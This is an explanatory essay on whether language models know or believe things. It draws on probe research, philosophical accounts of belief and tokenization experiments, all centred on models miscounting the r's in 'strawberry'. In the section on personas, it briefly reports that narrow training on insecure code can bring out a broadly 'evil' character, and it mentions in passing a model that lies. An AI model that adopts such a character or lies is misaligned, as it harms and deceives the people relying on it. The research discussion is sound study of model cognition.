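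Their theory suggests that if a model has several copies of a false letter count, correcting one may leave the others unchanged. The model could then answer the famous question correctly and still use the wrong number in a different task. There is already some evidence that models handle closely related questions separately. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, has reported that its model Claude uses different mechanisms to say that bananas are yellow and to judge that "bananas are yellow" is true.

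Other parts of the theory are harder to apply to language models. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that people's fragments form mainly around the places where they learned things, so that a word learned in a café is easier to recall there. A model doesn't learn in physical places. The nearest equivalent might be the kind of text in which a fact appeared during training, such as a spelling list or a recipe, but that is speculation.

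Separate stores are also hard to distinguish from a single store with a poor search procedure. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say they have "absolutely no idea" how to settle this for people, and they treat the two as equivalent for their purposes. Researchers have a better chance with language models, because they can look for a word's spelling in the model's hidden states while it miscounts the word's letters. If the spelling is there, the model failed to use information it had already retrieved. If the spelling is missing from those states but appears when someone asks for it, the model failed to retrieve it.

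## Knowledge as information stored inside the model

On the representationalist view, a model knows any true information it stores and can use, regardless of what it says. If researchers found the spelling of "strawberry" in a model's hidden states while it was answering that the word has two r's, a representationalist could conclude that the model knew the spelling.

Storing information is not enough for knowledge. A model may store the sentence "strawberry has two r's" because people have often written it online, without treating it as true. Representationalists therefore have to explain when an internal state represents the world and when such a state amounts to a belief.

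### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, and argue that language models meet all of them:

- **Information.** The state carries information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske required the state to make the thing certain under normal background conditions, while others require only that it make the thing more likely.
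- **Causal power.** The state helps to cause what the system does, a condition that Jerry Fodor defended.
- **Reasoning.** Fodor also held that a representation's effects must resemble ordinary reasoning.
- **Structure.** Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. After seeing how some reds correspond to numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could work out the codes for blues.
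- **Selection.** The state exists because some process favoured it for doing this job. Toads evolved states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because those states helped them catch flies. In a model, training plays the part of evolution.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists looked like "F5 D6 C3" and included no description of the board or the rules. A separate program could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7%.

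This satisfies the information condition, but if the hidden states recorded only the moves, a program that had learned the rules could reconstruct the board from them even though the model never did. (Similarly, a program that recognised token 101830 could memorise its spelling.) The researchers therefore edited the hidden states as if a square had changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is much better evidence that the model itself tracks the board.

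### How a probe is trained

The program that read the Othello board is a probe. To build one that separates true statements from false ones, researchers take four steps:

1. They collect statements with known answers, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, often the last token.
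3. They train a classifier to predict "true" or "false" from the hidden state alone. The language model's weights stay fixed.
4. They test the classifier on statements it has not seen.

Most probes use a simple formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe's weights were 1 and −1 with b = 0, the weighted sum would be 1 and p would be about 0.73. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. Researchers keep the formula simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the answer itself, which is the same concern raised in the Othello case.

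A common score for probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models store more facts than they express. They define knowledge of an answer by ranking. For a question q, take every pair made up of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã, and let S be any method of scoring answers using the model. Then

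K = (number of pairs where S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs).

A K of 1 means the score S ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. S is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

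| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K = 3/8. Another external method asks the model whether each answer is correct and uses the probability of "True" as the score, which gives K = 5/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

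The full study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the best external method had a K of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below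 1%.

These results are good evidence that the models contain information their ordinary answers don't reveal. But a model can rank an answer first without believing it. In the Volvo example, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, so it rated both correct answers as more likely wrong than right. They ranked first because the alternatives scored even lower.

The test also supplies a candidate answer, and the probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed it with the question. The probe therefore measures something closer to recognition than recall. It doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the hidden states while the model was generating its own answer.

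Finally, the definition averages over different wordings of a question, but the study used only one wording for each because sampling and marking so many answers already took a lot of resources. A different wording might have led the model to give some of the answers that seemed hidden.

### What other prompts bring out

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) pursued this possibility without probes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it finish the sentence or answer a question. A model "encodes" a fact if it gets most of its eight attempts right on at least one of these two tasks. It "knows" the fact only if it gets most of its eight attempts right on each of four other questions, asked without the article. These questions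 test the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. One direction, for example, might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The most capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly. Models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse when they could pick the right answer from a list.

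Part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from their definitions, since encoding requires passing at least one of two tests and knowing requires passing all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would meet the first standard 99% of the time but the second only 66% of the time. The definitions can't explain the whole difference, because the failures were concentrated in obscure facts and reversed questions.

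Calderon and colleagues suggest that some "hidden" knowledge may only need the right prompt. Their paper shares three authors with the earlier "Inside-Out" but uses "know" in nearly the opposite way. Under the definition in "Inside-Out", a model can know an answer perfectly and never give it, whereas Calderon and colleagues hold that a model doesn't know an answer it never gives, even if it has the fact stored.

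In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined a model's hidden states just before it began its answer, without supplying any candidate answers. They counted the first token of the correct answer as readable if, in the middle layers, it outscored up to eight rivals taken from the answers to similar questions. In a substantial share of the failures, the correct token was readable but the model chose another. Outscoring at most eight rivals is a modest standard, since the model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

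The researchers then edited the final hidden state to give the correct token as much support as correct answers usually had. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top prediction in more than half of the failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The edit's success is also poor evidence that the model knew the answer, because someone has to know the right answer to make the edit, and the same method could promote a wrong token.

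Another experiment avoided this problem. When a model answered a question correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another, Ruscio and Thompson copied hidden states from the successful attempt into the failed one. This increased support for the right answer. They used hidden states from questions about other facts as a comparison. The result suggests that the format affected how well the model retrieved a fact it had stored. Ruscio and Thompson call the answer "decodable" and avoid saying that the model knew or believed it.

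### Four criteria for a belief

When does readable information amount to a belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria. They are looking for an internal tag that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to output. Each criterion is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The tag should usually be right about claims the model can be expected to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, so a tag that was wrong about everything would explain little. One false letter count does not violate this criterion.
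- **Coherence.** The tags should fit together logically and survive rewording. A model that tagged the spelling claim as true and the count claim as false would be incoherent to that extent.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the tag should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. This is partly a practical requirement, because a probe that works only where researchers already know the answers can't tell them anything new.
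- **Use.** The tag should affect the output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it might recommend a newspaper instead.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test statements. It might be detecting claims that are easy to verify online, or that most Westerners believe. An early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell turned out to be detecting something other than truth. It did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

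Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing which claims are true. For example, we know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But many properties besides truth are also coherent, such as being true in a consistent work of fiction.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their hidden states along the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Probes trained on varied data found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism.

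The study makes it harder to dismiss belief-like states in large models altogether, but it doesn't show what a model believes about a particular word. A model with only moderate coherence could represent a word's spelling correctly and its letter count incorrectly. Uniformity also depended on varied training data, so a probe trained only on geography may work poorly on claims about letters.

### Readable information and what the model does with it

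A probe can detect information inside a model without predicting what the model will do. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. Probes separated the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 98% in every model, but the same probes were near chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong final answer.

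The models may have encoded the error without using it. Or they may have encoded it every time but corrected it only sometimes, in which case the probe's score would be high whether or not they recovered. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether its output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

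A probe sometimes adds nothing to what a reader can see in the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logic problems, then tried to predict which were correct. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it scored about 95% against the probe's 82% under strict marking. The models often failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers tended to look wrong. This is a serious problem for probes that judge long answers, but it matters less for "Inside-Out", where the candidates were mostly short names, which offer fewer such clues.

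Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model said "yes" every time, so its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid. A probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 96%.

Most of this information was in the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model's preference for "yes" over "no" is typically 9 for valid conclusions and 6 for invalid ones. It will always answer "yes", because both numbers are above zero, but anyone who can see the numbers can separate the two groups with a threshold of 7.5. The model's actual preferences had an AUROC of 89%, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was barely better than the output preferences, at 98.9% against 98.0%.

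A badly placed cutoff between right and wrong answers can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between a model's internal and external knowledge, because their formula only compares answers' scores with each other. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But they define knowledge as hidden only if no external method reveals it, and they could test only a few methods. A better way of asking the model to check its answers might narrow the gap.

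### A 98% probe and a 45% detection rate

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's written replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

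The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is a mistake. AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases, regardless of the cutoff between "hazard" and "harmless", while the detection rate depends on that cutoff. Even a perfect ranking could detect only 45% of hazards if the cutoff were overcautious. A fairer comparison treats the model's verdicts as a crude ranking with two levels. The model flagged 45.1% of hazards and correctly passed 84.4% of harmless cases, which gives an AUROC of about 65%.

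That is still far below 98%, but two features of the study probably exaggerate the difference. First, the researchers classified replies by keyword search, which missed some appropriate warnings. An improved search raised the detection rate to 72.9%. Second, a physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real messages would therefore reach an AUROC of about 83% without detecting any danger.

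Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's errors by changing its hidden states. Their most successful method fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but reversed 4 of 65 correct detections. Another method altered internal features statistically associated with hazards and changed no verdicts. This is some evidence that information a probe can read is not always in a form that controls the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model never uses the information, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the hidden state or intervened at only one of several layers that carry the information.

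### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that even a probe that passes the usual tests could not distinguish believing something from accepting it. Michael Bratman uses "accepting" a claim to mean treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent and drop the assumption when she goes home. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptances vary with what is at stake, so telling them apart requires watching what someone does in different situations.

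Fragmented belief raises the same difficulty, since a probe applied in one situation may miss information that is available only in another. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. Researchers had to notice that birds fly before they could ask how feathers help.

A defender of probes can reply that researchers can record hidden states in as many situations as they like, and that Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion already requires an effect on behaviour. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks probes are useless, but a defender who makes it concedes much of the argument. Researchers who record a model's hidden states while it spells a word, and again while it counts the letters, chose those tasks because the model behaves differently in them.

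The choice of situations can matter a lot, as it did for the small Qwen model. It gave the same answer 1,200 times, so it seemed unable to tell a valid conclusion from an invalid one. With four worked examples in the prompt, it was right 81% of the time, an improvement that was visible in its answers without a probe.

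## The case that there is no knower to credit

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "deflationists" for people who think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models. Searching a model's hidden states for the spelling of "strawberry" assumes that a model can know a spelling, which deflationists deny. For them, a miscount of the word's letters raises no puzzle about knowledge, because the model knew nothing before it answered and a correct answer wouldn't have changed that. If a model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, they would likewise say that the proof was correct but the model didn't know it was.

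### A model of text and the system around it

In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2024) distinguishes the "bare-bones" model from the system built around it. The bare-bones model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, while a chatbot also includes the software that picks tokens and manages turns in the conversation.

Asking the bare-bones model which country is south of Rwanda amounts to asking which words are likely to come next in human text. "Burundi" is a good answer, but knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan points out that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact about the world to know. He accepts that a model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but he considers "Wikipedia knew that" only a figure of speech.

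The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word differs from knowing a fact. It doesn't show that a system can't do both, since a model might predict "Burundi" by using a stored fact about Africa. Shanahan's main reason for caution is that believing something requires being able to revise the belief in light of evidence from the world. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of a simple chatbot that can't go and look when asked whether a pot is full of water.

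In the note, Shanahan also explains that the word "belief" is often inappropriate for models in cases where it would be appropriate for a person, and that it becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities such as seeing images, retrieving web pages, running Python code or controlling a robot. This is a point about how to use the word, though it is commonly misread as a claim to have discovered that models lack some inner ingredient.

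The pot example is a poor comparison for letter counting, because the letters of a word can be in the conversation. Once a user has typed them out, a chatbot can check its earlier answer against them and correct it, which is a limited way of going to look. If the model writes out the letters itself, however, they come from its weights, so it is only checking its count against its own memory of the spelling.

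Someone who treats a language model as an encyclopedia, and asks only what information it contains, still has to decide what a miscount shows about the rest of that information. A reader who finds a mistake in one encyclopedia entry has some reason to doubt the others, and how much depends on how the mistake arose.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the stronger claim that any implicit beliefs models have are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model that answers "two" might have a true belief that "two" often follows questions like this one. But what a system was trained to predict doesn't settle what its internal states represent. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only to predict moves, yet its internal states came to track the board.

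### Libraries, and books whose pages disagree

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this idea under the name "bibliotechnism". On this view, a model's words have only derivative meaning. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

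Unlike photocopiers, models produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can explain this. A program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replace the name at random, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new. The sentence is still meaningful because the program copied meaningful words and kept the original structure. A model could produce "strawberry has two r's" in a similar way, and the error, like a misprint, would not be a false belief.

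New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

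A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the reference came from the people who rated the model's answers during training, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the reply. Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each suggestion, though they consider the reader the most promising. For instance, they think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt and no user had meant anything by it.

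The simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, this is evidence that the model really has intentions and beliefs. The strength of the evidence depends on how plausible interpretationism is and on whether models can do this reliably. Lederman and Mahowald assume that they can for the sake of argument. The evidence also doesn't settle what any particular model believes about letters.

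Research on Claude has given the comparison with books a different basis. Anthropic found that Claude uses separate, unconnected mechanisms to say that bananas are yellow and to judge that statement true. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, discussed this finding with *MIT Technology Review*. He compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best food on page 17. He said there is no point in asking what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!"

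The finding is evidence against the idea that Claude uses a single internal record of what is true for every purpose. It is weaker evidence that Claude has no beliefs. People can also confirm a name they couldn't recall, and nobody concludes that they know nothing about it. The two mechanisms also agree in the banana case.

The comparison with a book works better across conversations than within one. Within a conversation, whatever a model writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction, while the text on one page of a book can't change the text on another. A model that spells out "strawberry" may then correct its count.

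### Belief and the standard of truth

Another argument for deflationism starts from what makes a belief defective. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, the fact that you aren't is no fault in your imagining. If you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set out an argument along these lines:

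1. A state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true.
2. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text.
3. A state can do that perfectly well while being false.
4. So none of the model's states are beliefs.

Suppose people online often write that "strawberry" has two r's. A state that leads the model to predict "two" when asked how many r's the word has would then be doing what it is supposed to do. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman concludes more generally that models can't have beliefs if belief is subject to any norms, even norms that are merely part of the concept of belief.

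Hofweber and colleagues accept the argument for models trained only to predict text. But companies train their chatbots further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and raters prefer truthful answers, among other things. Truth can then become one of the things the model's states are supposed to achieve. Giving the model a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters may only reward what they think is true. This objection would be weaker if the reward depended on a program checking the answer, which is easy to do for letter counts.

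Even a model trained only on prediction may predict better if it represents the world accurately. Hofweber and colleagues grant this but reply that accuracy is then just a means to prediction, so nothing would be wrong with a false state that predicted well.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish the arational from the irrational. A toaster is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because those standards apply and the person violates them. A model that only predicts text has no reason to be coherent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions, but training a model to be truthful gives it a reason, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. If such a model has beliefs, spelling "strawberry" correctly and miscounting its r's is a failure of rationality, and the inconsistency doesn't prove that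 it believes nothing.

To apply standards of coherence to degrees of belief, researchers need a way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and calculating

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that disagree. Dividing by the sum leaves out evasive replies. Suppose a model asked whether "strawberry" has exactly three r's agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes the subject. Its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the same calculation gives 0.5 for exactly two r's, the model is incoherent, because the two claims can't both be true and their probabilities should add up to no more than 1.

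The formula uses only a model's replies, so it would fail for a model that lies. The banana finding suggests another problem, because if Claude judges statements by one mechanism and produces facts by another, a model could score 0.9 for "three" and still answer "two" when asked for the number.

### Whether prediction explains belief away

Deflationists often say that a model is "just" predicting the next token or multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this explanation makes talk of belief unnecessary only if it competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs and is the better of the two.

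Describing a language model as a next-token predictor is often compatible with saying that it knows things. An account of someone's brain cells doesn't normally rule out an account of their beliefs, and anyone who denies that models have knowledge needs a reason to treat them differently. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic problem, so training on prediction may be one way of learning arithmetic.

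The explanation that a model "predicts the next token" is also not clearly better than one that credits it with knowledge. If the model is asked how many times a letter appears in a word, that explanation fits the answers "two" and "three" equally well, so it gives no reason to expect either. The hypothesis that the model knows the spelling but not the count is easier to prove wrong and more useful, because it implies that the model will spell the word correctly on request but miscount when it has to answer immediately.

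Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some debunking arguments may work. For example, the many reports of conscious experience in a chatbot's training data may fully explain its own reports of such experience. But they think models can have a lean kind of belief, which requires only an internal state with the right content and causal role. They treat people's habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots as some evidence for this, but it is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, a very simple chatbot like ELIZA could also fool people. Their criticism of the debunking arguments is more convincing than their positive case.

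In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs", a term that lets him discuss belief-like behaviour without first settling whether it involves genuine belief. A deflationist can accept the term, but it postpones the dispute. One can still ask whether a model that miscounts quasi-believes that "strawberry" has three r's, and nearly every disagreement about belief recurs as one about quasi-belief.

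### Which thing would be the knower

Even if there is a knower, it isn't obvious what it is. "The model" can refer to the trained network, the network as it runs in one conversation, a character the network plays, or a whole product.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the main answers to their title question, *Where is the Mind?* Chalmers rejects the trained network as a candidate because it is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit any one character. Goldstein and Lederman also reject the network as a whole. Guided by interpretationism, they look for something whose behaviour we could predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Hardware is no better a candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York,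 Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

A single conversation is more promising, but products sometimes switch models partway through one. Chalmers therefore identifies the conversation partner with the whole thread, including any change of model. Of the existing candidates, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation. They argue that a model keeps the results of its earlier processing, and that attention draws on them at every new token. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, 64,000 such connections (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions) feed into the prediction at the 101st token, each carrying 128 numbers. They use the same argument to answer Jonathan Birch, who thinks that little more than the transcript links one step to the next, and that a lasting conversation partner is an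 illusion.

The choice between these views affects who counts as knowing what. Suppose a fast model outputs that "strawberry" has two r's, and the product passes the user's next message to a reasoning model, which outputs three. On Chalmers's view, one conversation partner corrected itself. On the virtual-instance view, there were two partners, one wrong and one right, and neither corrected itself.

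Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the mind is a persona, a consistent character such as the helpful assistant. Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can bring out a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations, and researchers have found directions in models' hidden states that correspond to character traits. The knower could then be a persona within one conversation, or one that a model keeps across many. Batson suggested something similar when he said that Claude may wander off mid-conversation, leaving the user talking to "something else".

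If a user asks for a story told by a child who can't spell, the child may say that "strawberry" has two r's when the assistant would say three. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests treating even the ordinary assistant as a character with beliefs, played by the system. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that role play usually requires someone to play the role. An actor who plays a bad speller has beliefs about spelling that the character lacks, but a deflationist about models can't appeal to an actor's beliefs.

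### Knowing by running code

A chatbot that can run Python can easily count letters. The model writes `"strawberry".count("r")`, and the surrounding software converts its tokens to text. Python goes through the characters one by one and returns 3, which the software adds to the conversation. The network has to choose the right tool and pass on the result, but it never has to retrieve the spelling letter by letter.

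Suppose a network always answers "two" unless it runs code. The table shows whether each candidate knows how many r's there are.

| Candidate | Before the code runs | After the code runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained network | No | No, because its weights are the same as before |
| This conversation | No | Yes, from a reliable source |
| The assistant persona across all conversations | No | Doubtful, since the answer is available in only one of them |
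| The product with its tools | It can find out | Yes |

After the code has run, "the model knows how many r's there are" is false if "the model" means the network, but true if it means the conversation or the product. A strict deflationist would call it false on any of these readings. Unlike the result from Mathema's broken calculator, this one isn't lucky, because Python counts characters correctly every time.

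Before it runs the code, the product is like someone with a dictionary in their bag, who can look up a spelling but may not know it yet. How much credit it deserves depends on how reliably it uses the tool. A dispositionalist could say that it comes close to believing the right count all along if it runs code whenever someone asks about letters, but not if it does so only when a user complains. Shanahan says that access to outside sources makes the word "belief" only "a little less misleading", and he applies the word to the whole system, not to the network inside it.

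People with different purposes can reasonably choose different knowers. A customer who wants correct answers should care about the product. A researcher testing whether the weights contain the spelling of "strawberry" has to switch the tools off, because a correct answer from Python is no evidence of what the weights contain.

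## Where letter counting goes wrong: input, recall or output

To count the r's in "strawberry" without tools, a model has to read the word as tokens, recall which letters the tokens stand for, add up the r's and output the total. It can make an error at any step, and four of the main views about knowledge each fit errors at one step better than errors at the others.

| Where the error arises | What the model has | View that fits best |
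| --- | --- | --- |
| Input: the tokens hide the letters, and the model never learned them | Neither the spelling nor the count | Failure as ignorance |
| Recall: the model learned the letters but doesn't retrieve or use them when asked for a count | The spelling | Failure as a performance limit, or fragmented belief |
| Output: the model works out the right count but prints another number | The spelling and the count | Knowledge as stored information |

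The other views depend less on which stage fails. A dispositionalist considers what the model does under various conditions, whatever happens inside it. Someone who thinks the model isn't a knower at all can accept any of these results.

### How the split affects the count

If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, you might expect them to do better on words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tests for this effect with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large collection of text. Seven models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, had to answer with only a number.

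| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters in the word | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Give the position of a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Give the position of its last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The two location tasks numbered positions from 0, so a model that found the right letter but counted from 1 got no credit. On the last-occurrence task, models tended to give positions that were too high, as they would if they counted from 1. Some of the gap between 77% and 32% may therefore come from the numbering.

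Uzan and Pinter then correlated accuracy with various properties of the word, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. When models counted a given letter, accuracy fell as the true count rose (−0.31 on average) and as the word got longer (−0.21), but the number of tokens was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.05).

This is weaker evidence against the tokenization explanation than it looks. Tokens don't spell out the letters of "strawberry" whether the word is split into one token or three, so the number of tokens might not matter even if the hidden letters are the whole problem. The link with the true count may simply reflect a bias towards small numbers. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model with that bias would do well on most questions and badly on the r's in "strawberry". The models did tend to undercount, which is consistent with such a bias.

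Tokenization had a clearer effect on locating letters. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error was the length of the token that contained the letter (−0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones). This is consistent with long tokens hiding the order of their letters. But for some of the other models, the letter's position in the word mattered more.

### Showing the model the letters

A more direct test is to put the letters in front of the model and see whether it still miscounts. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, did this mainly with GPT-4o-mini, using random strings of two letters, such as a's and b's. In one format the letters ran together, so the tokenizer merged them into chunks. In another, punctuation forced every letter into a token of its own. These are the scores for counting the a's in strings of 20 to 30 letters, with 1,000 strings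 for each condition:

| | Model answers at once | Model reasons step by step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters run together | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Each letter separate | 15.8% | 81.6% |

Separating the letters and having the model reason each helped little without the other. Reasoning about merged letters even lowered the score, perhaps because the model had to break up each chunk before counting. Separating the letters helped immediate answers more when the strings were shorter, raising the score from 30.1% to 50.7%. Across the letters and lengths that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o-mini, separating the letters added at most 33.5 percentage points to immediate answers but up to 80.6 points when the model reasoned.

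By contrast, Xu and Ma (2024) concluded in *LLM The Genius Paradox* that tokenization does not cause letter-counting errors. They asked models how often a letter occurred in each of 500 English words, then altered the tokenization so that the models received each word one letter at a time. They also put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. None of these changes reliably helped, and some models did worse.

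Uzan and Pinter object that such changes make the input longer and unlike the text models learned from, and that this unfamiliarity could cancel out any benefit. Xu and Ma also gave models film reviews written letter by letter, and the models could still usually tell whether a review was positive. This only partly answers the objection, because a reader can miss several letters and still get the gist of a review, but missing one r makes a count wrong.

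The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. Zhang and colleagues found that separating the letters helps most when the model then goes through them one by one. If most of Xu and Ma's models answered without doing so, their result resembles the left-hand column of the table, where separating the letters made almost no difference. Miscounting would then have at least two causes: tokens hide the letters, and models count poorly in a single step even when the letters are separated.

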